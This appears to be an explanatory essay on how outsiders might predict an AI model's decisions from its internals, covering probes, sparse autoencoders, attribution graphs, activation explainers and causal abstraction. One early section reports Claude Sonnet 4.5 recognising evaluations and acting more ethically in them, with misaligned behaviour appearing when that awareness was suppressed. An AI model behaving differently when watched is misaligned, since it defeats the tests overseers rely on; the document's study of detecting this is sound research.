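# Predicting an AI system's decisions from its internal representations: what outsiders can learn

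## What it means for an outsider to predict a model's decisions from its internals

Interpretability is the branch of AI research that studies what a trained neural network has learned and why it behaves as it does, by examining its inner workings as well as its outputs. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026), a survey of the field, lists its aims as evaluating, predicting and controlling behaviour. Prediction matters especially to outsiders, meaning anyone who did not build the model and depends on others for access to it. Auditors, regulators and academics cannot retrain a model that worries them, so they can only try to work out what it will do.

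Suppose an auditor has run a language model on ten thousand test prompts, all requests to an assistant that handles a company's email, and has seen no misconduct. If the prompts were a random sample of such requests, the auditor can say with 95% confidence that the failure rate on further requests of this kind is below roughly 3 in 10,000, because (1 − p)^10,000 drops to 0.05 when p is about 0.0003. The company now wants to connect the model to its payment system, but none of the prompts involved payments. The bound doesn't apply to payment tasks, because the calculation assumes that new inputs come from the same source as the tested ones.

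The auditor lacks the model's decision procedure, which is the rule or algorithm by which it turns inputs into choices, including inputs it has not yet encountered. Two procedures can agree on every test and still differ on new inputs. In *Can Interpretation Predict Behavior on Unseen Data?*, Li, Kaufmann and colleagues (2025) deliberately created a small example by training networks to accept or reject strings of brackets, using only strings on which two rules agree. The counting rule accepts a string if it has as many opening as closing brackets. The nesting rule also requires the brackets to pair up in the right order. A network can follow either rule and score perfectly on these strings, so a perfect score doesn't show what it will do with a string like ")(", which passes the counting rule but fails the nesting rule.

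### Outputs, classes of inputs and algorithms

"Predicting a model" can mean several things, some much harder than others. The easiest is to predict its output on one given input. It is harder to predict whether some property of its behaviour holds for all or nearly all inputs in a class. An example is whether the model will ever approve a payment to an unverified account, however someone words the request. The hardest is to recover the algorithm itself, meaning the steps by which the network computes its outputs. In principle, the model's behaviour on every class of inputs would follow from that algorithm.

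Recovering the algorithm does not require tracing every part of the network that carries it out. The vision scientist David Marr distinguished between what a system computes, the algorithm it uses, and the machinery that implements the algorithm. Li and colleagues borrow this distinction and aim only at the first two levels, which might well be enough for an auditor too.

An outsider can predict a model's output on a known input without interpreting its internals. Anyone who has the weights, the learned numbers that define a network, can run the model on that input and see the result. If the model picks its words partly at random, a few dozen runs give the odds. A customer who can only send queries can do the same, as long as the company keeps serving the same version. Interpreting the internals won't predict the output better than running the model does.

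So interpretation has to prove useful on inputs that nobody can run in advance. Some classes of input are too large to list, such as every wording of a fraudulent invoice. Others are hard to stage because they involve real money, a long working history with one client, or events that have not happened yet. Running inputs in advance is even harder when the model acts through software tools. Each new input then depends on how the model's earlier actions changed its surroundings, so the auditor would need a copy of those surroundings too.

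The worst case for testing is a model that behaves differently when it recognises a test. *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability*, a December 2025 post by Neel Nanda's interpretability team at Google DeepMind, describes one. When Anthropic ran its Claude Sonnet 4.5 model through existing alignment tests, the rate of misaligned behaviour had fallen unexpectedly to 0%. The model had become much better at recognising evaluations, and in them it chose the most ethical action available. Anthropic's researchers then used a single pair of contrasting prompts to find a direction in the model's internal numbers that tracked being under evaluation. When they subtracted that direction while the model ran, the rate of misaligned behaviour rose to roughly 8%.

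Rerunning an unmodified copy on those tests would have kept producing the reassuring 0%. The higher figure also calls for caution because, as Nanda's team notes, it is difficult to verify that such a change comes from suppressing test-awareness rather than from a side effect of the intervention. Anthropic was working on its own model, whereas an outsider with only query access could have seen the 0% but would have had no way to investigate what produced it.

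Asking the model is not a reliable alternative. In his April 2025 essay *The Urgency of Interpretability*, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, compares it to finding out whether someone is a terrorist by asking them. He grants that how they answer might be informative, but says nobody would rely on it.

### What an inspection involves, and how to judge it

The internal numbers in the Sonnet case are activations, the values a network computes while it processes an input. Unlike the network's weights, which stay fixed once training ends, activations change with every prompt.

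A feature is a direction or pattern in the activations that researchers take to stand for one concept. Amodei reports that Anthropic found more than 30 million features in Claude 3 Sonnet, a medium-sized model, and suspects that even a small model may contain a billion or more concepts. An attribution is a claim that particular features contributed a stated amount to a particular output.

A probe is a small classifier trained to read one property from a model's activations, such as whether the user's request is harmful. A successful probe shows that the activations contain this information, but not that the model uses it.

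This is why researchers use interventions, in which they change the activations or disable a component and see what happens to the output. When Anthropic amplified a feature for the Golden Gate Bridge, the model began bringing up the bridge in unrelated conversations. The subtraction in the Sonnet case was also an intervention.

Researchers judge the explanations from such work by several standards, which are easily confused. Faithfulness is the degree to which an explanation matches the computation that produced the behaviour. Stability is the degree to which it stays the same, and stays true, across analysts, methods, inputs and versions of the model. An explanation can be stable but wrong if every analyst makes the same mistake, and it can be right about one prompt but useless for the next.

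Counterfactual simulatability is closer to what the auditor wants. *Do Models Explain Themselves?* (Chen, Zhong and colleagues, 2023) proposed it as a test of language models' explanations of their own answers. An explanation passes if an observer who has read it can predict what the model does when the input changes. In the paper's example, a model answers that eagles can fly and explains that all birds can fly. An observer would infer that the model would also say penguins can fly. If it answers "no" for penguins, the explanation has misled the observer, even if it sounded sensible. An auditor can apply the same test to a list of internal features instead of a verbal explanation.

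Li and colleagues likewise want researchers to measure understanding by predictions on unseen inputs, and not only by predictions of what an intervention will do. Their own results show that success at the first doesn't guarantee success at the second. They could forecast which bracket rule a network would follow from its attention patterns, which record how strongly the network draws on each symbol in the string. Yet when they disabled some of the components whose patterns had predicted the rule, they found that those components had been working against it, so the patterns were good evidence of the rule but did not explain its cause well.

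An outsider usually has to rely on faithfulness to predict a model's decisions. There is some reason to expect a reading that describes the model's actual computation to hold on new inputs, but very little reason to expect that of a correlation seen once. Li and colleagues could do without faithfulness because they trained 270 networks on the bracket task and could check across all of them which patterns went with which rule. An auditor with one commercial model has no similar networks to compare it with.

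Every such prediction also needs to be compared with one made from inputs and outputs alone. If a model refuses 95% of requests in some class, someone who always guesses "refuse" will be right 95% of the time, so a predictor that uses the model's internal features and reaches 96% adds only one percentage point. A more serious baseline would be a person or another language model that has studied the test transcripts and extrapolates from them. The difference between the predictor's score and the baseline's is called the uplift, and it measures how much the internals contributed.

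*The Misguided Quest for Mechanistic AI Interpretability* (Dan Hendrycks and Laura Hiscott, AI Frontiers, 2025) cites a comparison in which sparse autoencoders, a leading tool for extracting features, did worse than a simple baseline at detecting harmful intent in users' messages. Nanda's team had expected probes built on those features to work better on unfamiliar kinds of input, but reports that this was largely false.

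### Three assumptions

Anyone outside the company who claims to predict a model's decisions from its internals assumes that they have enough access to the model, that their attribution is faithful to the model's computation, and that the attribution stays valid across analysts, inputs and versions. Any one of these assumptions can be wrong even if the other two are right.

Outsiders most often lack access to a model's internals because the developer allows only queries. They can also have excellent tools but no way to use them on the model they want to study. Goodfire, an interpretability company, published striking results in autumn 2026 on models whose weights anyone can download. In *Datasets Determine the Difficulty of Interpretability*, the pseudonymous testingthewaters (2026) praised the work and regretted that "we have no idea" whether the techniques apply to laboratories' models with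 non-public architectures, but thought some of it would probably transfer.

Hendrycks and Hiscott cite saliency maps as an example of a failure of faithfulness. These maps highlight the parts of a picture that supposedly mattered to an image classifier, and they often looked convincing. But when researchers set layers of the trained network to random values, which destroyed much of what it had learned, the maps barely changed. The maps therefore can't have been showing what the network had learned to look for.

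Their example of instability is a neuron in BERT, an early language model. Researchers collected the sentences that activated it most strongly and found a compelling theme. When they used a different collection of sentences, the theme disappeared and the neuron responded most strongly to another kind of sentence. Something similar happened in a months-long study of Chinchilla, a 70-billion-parameter model from DeepMind. The components that researchers had identified for a task performed less well when the task's format changed slightly, which is a far smaller change than moving from email to payments.

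### What researchers expect

People disagree about how much of this can succeed. The most ambitious hope to reverse-engineer networks well enough to check them. Elhage and colleagues, in a 2021 paper that testingthewaters quotes, compared the task to recovering readable source code from a compiled program, and thought it might even help anticipate safety problems in models that did not yet exist. Chris Olah, the Anthropic co-founder who did most to establish the field, described the hardest of the auditor's targets when he asked in TIME's *How This Tool Could Decode AI's Inner Mysteries*, "What are the algorithms that are embedded in these models?"

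Amodei writes that developers cannot meaningfully predict misaligned behaviour, and so struggle to rule it out, because they do not understand the mechanisms inside their models. He wants something like an MRI scan for AI, a checkup with a high probability of finding a wide range of faults, and in April 2025 he said he would bet strongly on achieving this within five to ten years. Anthropic's nearer goal was for interpretability to reliably detect most model problems by 2027. Amodei also argues that interpretability should serve as the test set for alignment, with ordinary training methods as the training set. Developers should therefore, in his view, be very hesitant to train a production model on interpretability readings, because the readings would then stop being independent evidence.

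Olah has been more cautious than this might suggest. Hyperdimensional's *The Beauty of Something Grown* quotes him as saying that a large fraction of a network may be "effectively unobservable dark matter".

The boldest statement of the hope in 2026 was Nick Cammarata's October essay for Goodfire, *Neural Networks Are Already Clean*, which he labels a working hypothesis. He argued that researchers had misread the evidence that networks pack unrelated concepts into the same neurons. In a preliminary audit of Qwen3-32B, an open model, he classified about 90% of "neuron poles" (a pole is one direction in which a neuron can respond) as having one main job. Around 7% had two related jobs, and 2 to 4% remained unexplained. He now estimates that about 70% of a random sample of 500 neurons in GPT-2 XL, an older model, have one main meaning; in 2023 he had interpreted 1.7% of the model's neurons.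 The blogger thezvi cautions in *I Can See Everything* that the jump from 1.7% to 90% is not a like-for-like comparison.

Even if we accept these figures, they concern labels for individual parts, and a decision comes from parts in combination. Hindustan Times' *AI models may not be so opaque after all* reports Nanda's objection that someone may understand some of what a neuron does and still be unable to guarantee the complete picture. A neuron for pointed objects could be part of a plan to take over the world whenever it fires together with a neuron for socks. He called the work interesting but "not a significant update to the big picture of interpretability", according to IBTimes UK's *Neural Networks Are 'Already Clean' Says the Researcher*.

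That reply matches the position his team had taken ten months earlier, that studying internals yields useful but very incomplete understanding. The team had set out to reverse-engineer networks completely but, disappointed by the progress, gave that up as its main goal. One reason was that sparse autoencoders leave a sizeable error when they reconstruct a model's activations, and the error shows no sign of going away. Another was self-repair, in which other parts of a network compensate when researchers disable one, making the results of interventions harder to interpret. The team doesn't rule out that complete reverse-engineering could eventually work. It wants researchers to judge any method by its results on concrete tasks, such as predicting which changes to a prompt will stop an unwanted behaviour. Nanda told 80,000 Hours that he had become "a big convert to probes", which he called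 simple and boring, and that safety needs a portfolio of methods, each adding some confidence.

Hendrycks and Hiscott are the hardest on the field, but they object to building up an understanding from neurons and circuits, not to all inspection of internals. They point out that meteorologists don't forecast the weather molecule by molecule, and that large networks are similarly complex systems. Their strongest argument is that compressing a model into an explanation a person can hold in mind loses the unusual cases, which are often where the danger lies. An advanced model's weights run to terabytes, while such an explanation runs to perhaps a paragraph. They recommend studying representations instead, which are patterns of activity across many neurons, and they think analysis at this level is often enough to predict behaviour. When Nanda's team announced its change of course, a comment under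 *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability*, evidently by Hendrycks, thanked Nanda for saying so openly and called the outcome "entirely foreseeable".

The compression argument is strong against anyone who promises to recover a model's whole algorithm. It is weaker against the auditor's middle target, because a property of a model's behaviour can have a short description even when the model is enormous. One direction in the activations was enough to move Sonnet 4.5 from 0% to about 8%. Hendrycks and Hiscott could fairly cite that result in support of their view, since it came from a representation rather than a circuit. But a summary at the level of representations is also a compression, and it can lose the same unusual cases. Only predictions on untried inputs can show whether it loses fewer of them.

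## How methods attribute behaviour to internal features

Almost all current language models are transformers, and the methods for inspecting them follow the transformer's layout. The network splits text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and keeps a vector (a long list of numbers) called the residual stream for each one. Each layer in turn reads from this vector and adds to it. Attention layers move information from one token's vector to another's, while multi-layer perceptron (MLP) layers process each token's vector separately. After the last layer, the network turns the final token's vector into a score, or logit, for every token that could come next.

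### Linear probes

An auditor who wants to know whether a model's activations distinguish harmful requests from harmless ones can train a linear probe. The auditor labels a few thousand requests, runs them through the model and saves the vector h that one layer produces for each. The probe then computes

p = σ(w · h + b)

Here w is a vector with one weight for each number in h, b is a constant, and the function σ maps the result to a value between 0 and 1, so the auditor can read p as the probability that the request is harmful. Training adjusts w and b until p matches the labels as closely as possible. The auditor only needs read access to the model's activations.

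The probe predicts the label on further requests of the same kind. It predicts what the model will do only if the auditor has separately established that the label correlates with the behaviour. Barez and colleagues recount how researchers between 2016 and 2019 catalogued many kinds of information in activations, such as sentence length, which a network may or may not use. A probe also finds only what someone thought to label, a serious drawback for an auditor who doesn't yet know what might be wrong with the model.

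### Sparse autoencoders

A sparse autoencoder needs no labels. It is a second network that rewrites each activation vector as a combination of a few features from a large dictionary, and it learns the dictionary from the activations themselves. It works in two steps:

f = ReLU(W_enc h + b_enc)

ĥ = W_dec f + b_dec

The encoder turns h into a much longer list f, with one entry per feature, and ReLU sets every negative entry to zero. The decoder then tries to rebuild h from f. Training minimises

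L = ‖h − ĥ‖² + λ Σ |f_i|

The first term measures the reconstruction error. The second adds up the feature activations, and minimizing it pushes most of them to zero. A larger constant λ leaves fewer features active but allows more reconstruction error.

For each prompt, the auditor gets a short list of active features and their strengths. The features are unlabelled, so someone has to read the passages that activate each one most and write a label for it. Training the dictionary requires activations from a large body of text, but applying it to a prompt requires only the activations for that prompt.

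Wrong labels can lead to wrong predictions. In *Circuit Tracing*, Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues (2025) had a rare chance to check their labels, because they studied features for adding two-digit numbers and could test each one on every possible sum. (Their features came from a transcoder, a close relative of the sparse autoencoder.) From text samples alone, they had thought one feature represented sums ending in 5, but it actually responded when the model added a number ending in 6 to one ending in 9. Someone relying on the original label would wrongly expect the feature to be active on 17 + 28. The researchers expected labelling to be much harder outside arithmetic, where a model may have "dozens of gradations of refusal features".

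Features tend to be narrower than the concepts people care about. Ameisen and colleagues wrote twelve prompts that Claude 3.5 Haiku, a small commercial model from Anthropic, completes with the word "during", and found no feature that was active on all twelve. Larger dictionaries made the features narrower still. A narrow feature can also take over part of a broader one, leaving, for example, a feature for American cities except New York and Los Angeles. An auditor who labelled it "American cities" would wrongly expect it to be active for those two, which are among the cities most likely to come up. A second training run may also produce a different dictionary.

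### Ablation and activation patching

A list of active features doesn't show which of them affect the output, so researchers change activations and observe what happens. In ablation, they set a feature or component to zero, or to its average value, and run the model again. In activation patching, they run the model on two prompts and copy some activations from the second run into the first. If the first run then produces the second prompt's output, the copied activations carried the information that caused the outputs to differ. Both techniques require changing activations while the model runs, which takes more access than a probe needs.

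In *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025) asked Claude 3.5 Haiku to name the capital of the state containing Dallas, and it answered Austin. To test whether the model had worked out "Texas" on the way or memorised the answer, they replaced its Texas features with California features from a matching prompt about Oakland. The model then answered Sacramento. This supports the prediction that if the model's representation of the state changes, its answer will change to the new state's capital. The model also had a shortcut from Dallas to Austin, which ran alongside the two-step route through Texas.

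A successful intervention can still mislead, because researchers often have to strengthen features more than the network ever does by itself. When Lindsey and colleagues replaced features for "antonym" with features for "synonym", the model gave synonyms, including in French and Chinese. But they set the new features to six times their ordinary strength, and the change took effect only from about four times upward. The result shows that the features can control the answer at such strengths, but leaves open whether they do so in ordinary use.

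Researchers can combine many such interventions to find a circuit. *Position-aware Automatic Circuit Discovery* (Haklay, Orgad and colleagues, 2025) defines a circuit as a minimal part of the model's computation that carries out a specific task. The paper points out that existing circuit-finding methods assume that position in the text makes no difference. This assumption is risky for an outsider, because the crucial word may well be in a different position in a new input.

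### Attribution graphs

Researchers use patching to test a hypothesis they already have. They use attribution graphs, which Ameisen and colleagues introduced in March 2025, to generate hypotheses about all the steps that led from one prompt to one output token.

They begin by training a stand-in for the model's MLP layers. A sparse autoencoder describes the activations at one point in the network, whereas a transcoder imitates a computation: it takes the input of an MLP layer and tries to produce the same output using a few active features. In their cross-layer version, the features at each layer read from the residual stream there and can contribute to the output of every later MLP layer as well. If a^k stands for the feature activations at layer k, the imitation of the MLP output at layer ℓ is

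ŷ^ℓ = Σ W_dec^(k→ℓ) a^k, summed over all layers k up to ℓ

The training loss again combines reconstruction error with a penalty for using many features. The largest version for Claude 3.5 Haiku had 30 million features.

Replacing the original MLP layers with these features gives a "replacement model", which is a rough copy of the original. For a small 18-layer test model, the best replacement chose the same next token as the original on 50% of prompts, though the researchers excluded easy cases where the original was more than 80% confident.

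To study a single prompt, they therefore add an error term at each layer to make up the difference between the copy's output and the original's, and they freeze the attention patterns at their values from the original run. The copy then matches the original exactly on that prompt, but only because these corrections force it to. They compare it to a Taylor approximation, which matches a function at one point and becomes less accurate farther away.

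Freezing these parts makes the direct effect of one feature on another linear. The graph's edge from a source feature s to a target feature t has the strength

A(s→t) = a_s × w(s→t)

where a_s is the activation of the source and w(s→t) is the weight of the connection on this prompt. If a "Dallas" feature had activation 4 and its connection to a "Texas" feature had weight 0.5, it would contribute 2. Adding up all incoming edges gives the target feature's total input, which is why these attributions can be stated amounts instead of impressions.

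Even a short prompt can produce a graph with millions of edges. A pruning step removes the nodes and edges that matter least to the output, typically cutting the number of nodes tenfold while losing about 20% of the behaviour explained. Researchers then group similar features by hand and draw a simplified diagram.

This work requires the model's weights, so outsiders can do it only on models whose weights are public. Somebody also has to pay for training the transcoders. Anthropic's *Open-sourcing circuit tracing tools* (2025) announced *circuit-tracer*, a free library that builds the graphs and lets users set features to any value and observe how the output changes. Neuronpedia, a public platform for interpretability tools, has since published joint replications and extensions by researchers from Anthropic, Decode, EleutherAI, Goodfire and Google DeepMind.

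### How Claude 3.5 Haiku adds 36 and 59

The most thoroughly studied graph is for the prompt "calc: 36+59=", which Claude 3.5 Haiku completes with 95. Ameisen and colleagues first ran the model on all 10,000 sums of two numbers from 0 to 99 and plotted each feature's activity on a grid with one number along each axis. A feature for sums near 92 appears as a diagonal band, and a feature for adding a number ending in 6 to a number ending in 9 appears as a regular pattern of dots.

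One path in the graph estimates the size of the answer. A feature for adding something near 57 feeds into one for adding something near 36 to something near 60, which feeds into a feature for sums near 92. A separate path works out the last digit. Features for numbers ending in 6 and in 9 feed into the feature for that pair of endings, and this one promotes sums ending in 5. The model has in effect memorised the addition table for single digits. Where the paths meet, "near 92" and "ends in 5" together give 95. (The researchers also describe a path of intermediate precision.)

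The estimate only needs to be less than five away from the true sum, because numbers ending in 5 are ten apart. The estimate of 92 is three away from 95 and seven away from 85, so it picks out 95.

Lindsey and colleagues then asked the model how it had got its answer. It replied that it had added the ones to make 15, carried the 1 and added the tens, which is the method children learn at school. A graph for this version of the question contained the same addition features as before. The researchers suggest that the model learned to explain addition by imitating explanations in its training text, but learned to add through a separate process. Both methods give the right answer when they work properly, but they would produce different mistakes. If the model used the method in the graph and its size estimate on another sum was off by more than five, its answer would be wrong by ten with the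 correct last digit, whether or not the sum involved a carry. If it used the schoolbook method, it would be wrong by ten when it failed to carry.

To test the graph, Ameisen and colleagues reversed the sign of chosen features. Suppressing a last-digit feature on either number shut down the whole last-digit path and left the size estimate mostly intact. Suppressing the approximate-size features did the opposite, which is good evidence for two separate paths. The exact answers were harder to predict. With the "ends in 6" feature suppressed, the model gave 98 with high confidence, as though both numbers ended in 9. By the same logic, suppressing "ends in 9" should have produced 92, but the answer was 91. The researchers warn against reading much into such numbers.

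The 98 wouldn't refute the schoolbook account either, since 39 + 59 is 98. An outsider could tell the two accounts apart with an intervention that removes the carry, such as replacing the feature for endings 6 and 9 with one for endings 1 and 2. On the schoolbook account, the last digit becomes 3 and the carry disappears, so the answer should be 83. On the two-path account, the size estimate is still about 92, so the answer should be 93.

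Lindsey and colleagues made a swap of this kind in a different setting. They noticed that the feature for 6 and 9 was also active on academic citations. In a citation to volume 36 of the journal *Polymer*, the model had to supply the year, which it could do by adding 36 to 1959, the year before the journal began. When the researchers replaced the feature with the one for two numbers ending in 9, the predicted year changed from 1995 to 1998. The 6-and-9 feature was also active in tables of astronomical measurements, where a period starting at minute 6 and lasting about 39 minutes ends at minute 45.

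This is more useful to an outsider than the model's answer to 36 + 59, which anyone can check by running the model. It suggests that wherever the model has to add numbers ending in 6 and 9, even in text that doesn't look like arithmetic, this feature will push the answer towards a final 5. But features that promote an answer don't always determine the output. Given the line of code "assert (4 + 5) * 3 ==", the model correctly writes 27. The features for 4 + 5 promote 9 as the answer, but other features, which respond to the type of expression, make the model use the 9 as an intermediate step.

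### Where the graphs fail

Addition is a favourable case. Lindsey and colleagues estimate that their graphs gave satisfying insight on about a quarter of the prompts they tried. Their published examples come from that quarter, and they say that even in these, the findings cover a small fraction of what the model is doing.

Error terms account for some of what is missing. They feed into later features but have no inputs of their own, so influence can't be traced back past them. The largest dictionary for Claude 3.5 Haiku had a normalised reconstruction error of 21.7%, and the error can be far larger on strange inputs. Ameisen and colleagues gave the model a request for password-stealing software with scrambled spelling and capitals, and the model refused. Nearly all the nodes on the scrambled words were error terms, so the researchers couldn't trace where the refusal came from, even though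 this is the kind of input an auditor would most want explained.

Freezing the attention patterns leaves another gap, because a graph can then show that information moved from one word to another but not why. For example, when a multiple-choice question asks when the Second World War ended, the model picks "(B) 1945", and the graph traces this to a feature that marks the correct option. The graph doesn't show how the model identified 1945 as correct. Ameisen and colleagues found many such cases and call the graphs "essentially useless" in them. Four months later, *Tracing Attention Computation Through Feature Interactions* (Kamath, Ameisen and colleagues, 2025) described a way to explain attention patterns by the features that interact to produce them, and added this information to the graphs.

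The graphs also show only active features, but a decision may depend on a feature that has been suppressed. In Claude 3.5 Haiku, for example, the names of well-known people suppress "can't answer" features. To explain why the model makes up an answer about someone obscure, a researcher needs to know why those features were off. Comparing the graphs for a famous name and an invented one can reveal the features, but only if the researcher already suspects that they exist.

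The stand-in may also work differently from the model. Ameisen and colleagues compared the graph's estimates of one feature's influence on another with the effect of actually ablating the first, and found a rank correlation of 0.72. They also made the same changes in the stand-in and in the original model. One layer later the effects were reasonably similar, with a cosine similarity of about 0.8 (1 would mean the same direction), but the differences grew quickly over further layers. Interventions are the main safeguard against such errors, but the published ones are somewhat lenient tests. The researchers usually changed whole groups of features, held attention fixed, and reported the layer at which the effect was largest. Their technique also guarantees some of the agreement between graph and model in the layers before the intervention ends. Lindsey and colleagues therefore put the most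 weight on changes in the model's final output.

### Models that describe activations in words

Graphs take a trained researcher a long time to read, and activation explainers are meant to replace that work with plain language. In *Activation Oracles*, Karvonen, Chua and colleagues (2025) trained language models, the oracles, to answer questions about another model's activations, given as input. In their main illustration, the model being examined plays the party game Taboo and has to make the user guess the word "tree" without saying it. The oracle identifies the aim of the game and the secret word from the activations.

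An oracle's training data consists largely of questions whose answers researchers already know, such as questions about an instruction they gave the model. The oracle is also trained to predict the text before or after a set of activations. As a result, it may reconstruct the surrounding text from the activations and answer from that text, a problem that *Building Better Activation Oracles* (2026) calls text inversion. The auditor then learns nothing they couldn't have learned by reading the prompt.

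Natural-language autoencoders do without questions. Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026), in *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, train two modified copies of the model under study. The first, the verbaliser, turns an activation h into a passage of text z. The second, the reconstructor, sees only the text and tries to recover the activation. Training minimises the average of

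‖h − R(z)‖²

where R(z) is the reconstructor's attempt. The idea is that a text from which one can rebuild the activation must contain much of what the activation contained. The researchers measure success as the fraction of variance explained, which is 0 for always guessing the average activation and 1 for perfect recovery. Initial training on summaries of text brings it to between 0.3 and 0.4, and the full method to between 0.6 and 0.8.

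That formula does not reward the text for being true, and the text is often false. For one passage about Korean historical records, the verbaliser produced a false claim that the passage named a particular chronicle. The rate of such false claims stayed roughly flat during training, even as reconstruction improved. Claims were more reliable when they concerned the general theme rather than specifics, or when they recurred across neighbouring tokens. But the researchers could establish this only for claims about the input text, which they could check directly. The error rate for claims that a model "suspects" something is unknown because nobody can check them this way.

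Activation oracles also make things up, and Fraser-Taliente and colleagues think this is harder to spot in oracles because they can use the question to produce a plausible answer. Rewording a question also changed the scores of the researchers' own oracles by up to 10%, though they had used a minimal training recipe.

Editing a verbaliser's description can partly test whether it reflects what drives the model's output. When Claude Opus 4.6 was about to write the second line of a rhyming couplet, the verbaliser's text mentioned a rabbit. The researchers replaced the rabbit with a mouse throughout the text and changed related details, such as its carrots. They then ran both versions through the reconstructor and added the difference to the model's activations. About half the time, the couplet no longer ended in "rabbit". The description had therefore captured something that influenced the output,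 though a 50% success rate leaves much unexplained.

A reading from an explainer is best treated as a lead to check with another method. During the audit of Opus 4.6 before its release, investigators gave the model an arithmetic problem whose answer was 491 and a calculation tool rigged to return 492. The model reported 491 and didn't mention the conflict. Text from the verbaliser suggested that the model had worked out the answer before calling the tool. An attribution graph built from sparse-autoencoder features supported this account. In the graph, a feature for "ends in 91", computed while the model read the question, outweighed one for "ends in 92" on the tool's output, and the model's attention drew more strongly on its earlier answer than on the tool's.

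Training an explainer requires the model's activations and, in practice, a copy of the model to start from. Outsiders can try explainers that are already trained on Neuronpedia's *Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026), which covers a Llama model with 70 billion parameters and a Gemma model with 27 billion.

How much of a model's internal state can anyone put into words? *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* (Gurnee and colleagues, July 2026) offers a partial answer. For each layer, the researchers measured how a small change in the activations shifts the final layer's output at the same token and all later ones, and averaged this over a thousand prompts:

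J = average of ∂h_final / ∂h_layer

Multiplying an activation by J and converting the result into token scores gives a list of words that the activation tends, across contexts, to make the model say at some point. While Claude Sonnet 4.5 counted to five as instructed, the list included "halfway" and "done", neither of which was in the prompt or the answer. The researchers use the term "J-space" for the part of the activations that such words capture. When they suppressed it, the model still wrote fluently but struggled with more complex reasoning. So the states that can be put into words seem to be mostly those involved in deliberate, multi-step work, while grammar and the recall of simple facts seem to happen largely outside them. The method covers only concepts that fit into a single token and gives mostly noise in the first third of the layers, so an auditor can't take a word's absence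 from the list as proof that the model isn't using the concept. The paper borrows its framework from a theory of human consciousness, and Anthropic invited two of that theory's developers, Dehaene and Naccache, to comment. In *Does Claude possess a conscious global workspace?* (2026), they note that the report was still changing during their exchanges with one of its authors, partly in response to their queries.

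### From one prompt to a general rule

An attribution graph describes one run of the model, but a decision procedure has to cover inputs that nobody has run, and graphs can differ even between prompts with the same meaning. When Lindsey and colleagues asked Claude 3.5 Haiku for the opposite of "small" in English, French and Chinese, 20 of the 27 features that they had grouped as multilingual were active on all three prompts, but only 10 were important enough to survive pruning in all three graphs. They also found that the model often chooses a rhyming word before it starts writing the line, but they found features for such a word in only about half of the poems they examined. They couldn't tell whether the model doesn't always plan ahead or the dictionary lacks some of the features.

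To turn a graph into a rule, a researcher first needs to know which inputs in the whole class activate each feature. For addition, the grids of 10,000 sums showed this for every input. No one can make such a grid for fraudulent invoices, so the researcher has to rely on imperfect labels.

The rule also needs connections that hold from one prompt to the next. Ameisen and colleagues calculate these from the transcoder's weights, as the overlap between the direction that feature s writes into the residual stream and the direction that feature t reads from it:

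V(s,t) = (Σ W_dec,s) · W_enc,t

where the sum runs over the layers between the two features. Among millions of features, many pairs overlap by accident. Such pairs can have a large V and yet never be active together, so the connection never affects anything. When the researchers kept only features that were active on at least ten of the 10,000 sums, most of the remaining connections made sense. Features for 6 + 9 and for 7 + 8 both fed into the one for numbers ending in 5, for example. That is close to a general procedure for one narrow task.

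For text in general, Ameisen and colleagues multiply V by a measure of how often the two features are active together in sample data. This removes many accidental connections, but it handles inhibition poorly, because a feature that reliably switches another off is rarely active alongside it. Auditors could also miss connections that matter only on unusual inputs, which score low because the sample contains few such inputs. Ameisen and colleagues had some success beyond arithmetic, such as finding that features for particular kinds of harm feed into a general "harmful request" feature, but they mostly found the general connections hard to understand.

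Even a complete set of connections between features would not show when the model uses the procedure. Before the model can add 36 to 1959, it has to recognise that a citation calls for addition and find the two numbers. Lindsey and colleagues leave how it does this to future work. The answer probably depends in part on attention, which the general weights don't cover. An auditor in a similar position would know how a model checks an invoice but not which emails it treats as invoices.

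Finally, researchers have to test the rule on inputs that were not used to find it. Before the test, they need to specify the class of inputs and write down the outputs the rule predicts, along with the effects it predicts for particular interventions, such as 93 instead of 83 in the addition example. Causal abstraction, a mathematical theory of when a simple algorithm can stand in for a network, defines the results such interventions must produce. Ameisen and colleagues say that, ideally, one should be able to predict how changing any feature at any layer affects every other feature. They report that they can do this reasonably well a few layers ahead, and much less well beyond that.

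## When internals fix a single decision procedure, in theory

Anyone who claims that a network follows a particular algorithm should be able to say what result would prove them wrong. Matching outputs aren't enough to establish the claim, so causal abstraction also requires the network and the algorithm to respond in the same way when someone changes their intermediate values. An auditor can conclude that an algorithm that passes this test is the model's decision procedure only if no other algorithm passes too, a property researchers call identifiability. In networks small enough to check, other algorithms have nearly always passed.

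### Swapping values between inputs

A claim of this kind begins with a high-level algorithm, such as schoolbook addition, which has an intermediate variable for the carry. A map then links each variable to some part of the network's activations. Researchers test the map with interchange interventions, a form of activation patching in which they first use the algorithm to predict the result.

*Parasite Features* (Sutter, Yao and colleagues, 2026) illustrates this with two sums. Adding 27 and 64 involves a carry, but adding 18 and 11 doesn't. If you work out 27 + 64 on paper but use the carry from 18 + 11, you get 81 instead of 91. To make the same change in the network, researchers run it on 18 + 11, save the activations that supposedly hold the carry, and paste them in while the network runs on 27 + 64. If the network also answers 81, it passes the test on this pair of inputs.

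The share of pairs on which the network passes is the interchange intervention accuracy, or IIA:

IIA = (1/|X|²) Σ_b Σ_s 1[N(b, h ← h(s)) = A(b, v ← v(s))]

The sums run over every base input b (here 27 + 64) and every source input s (here 18 + 11) in the set of inputs X. N(b, h ← h(s)) is the network's output on b when h, the chosen part of its activations, is set to its value on s. A(b, v ← v(s)) is the algorithm's output on b after the same swap of its variable v. The bracket is 1 if the two outputs match and 0 otherwise. Even adding two whole numbers below 100 gives 100 million pairs of base and source inputs, so researchers usually test a random sample.

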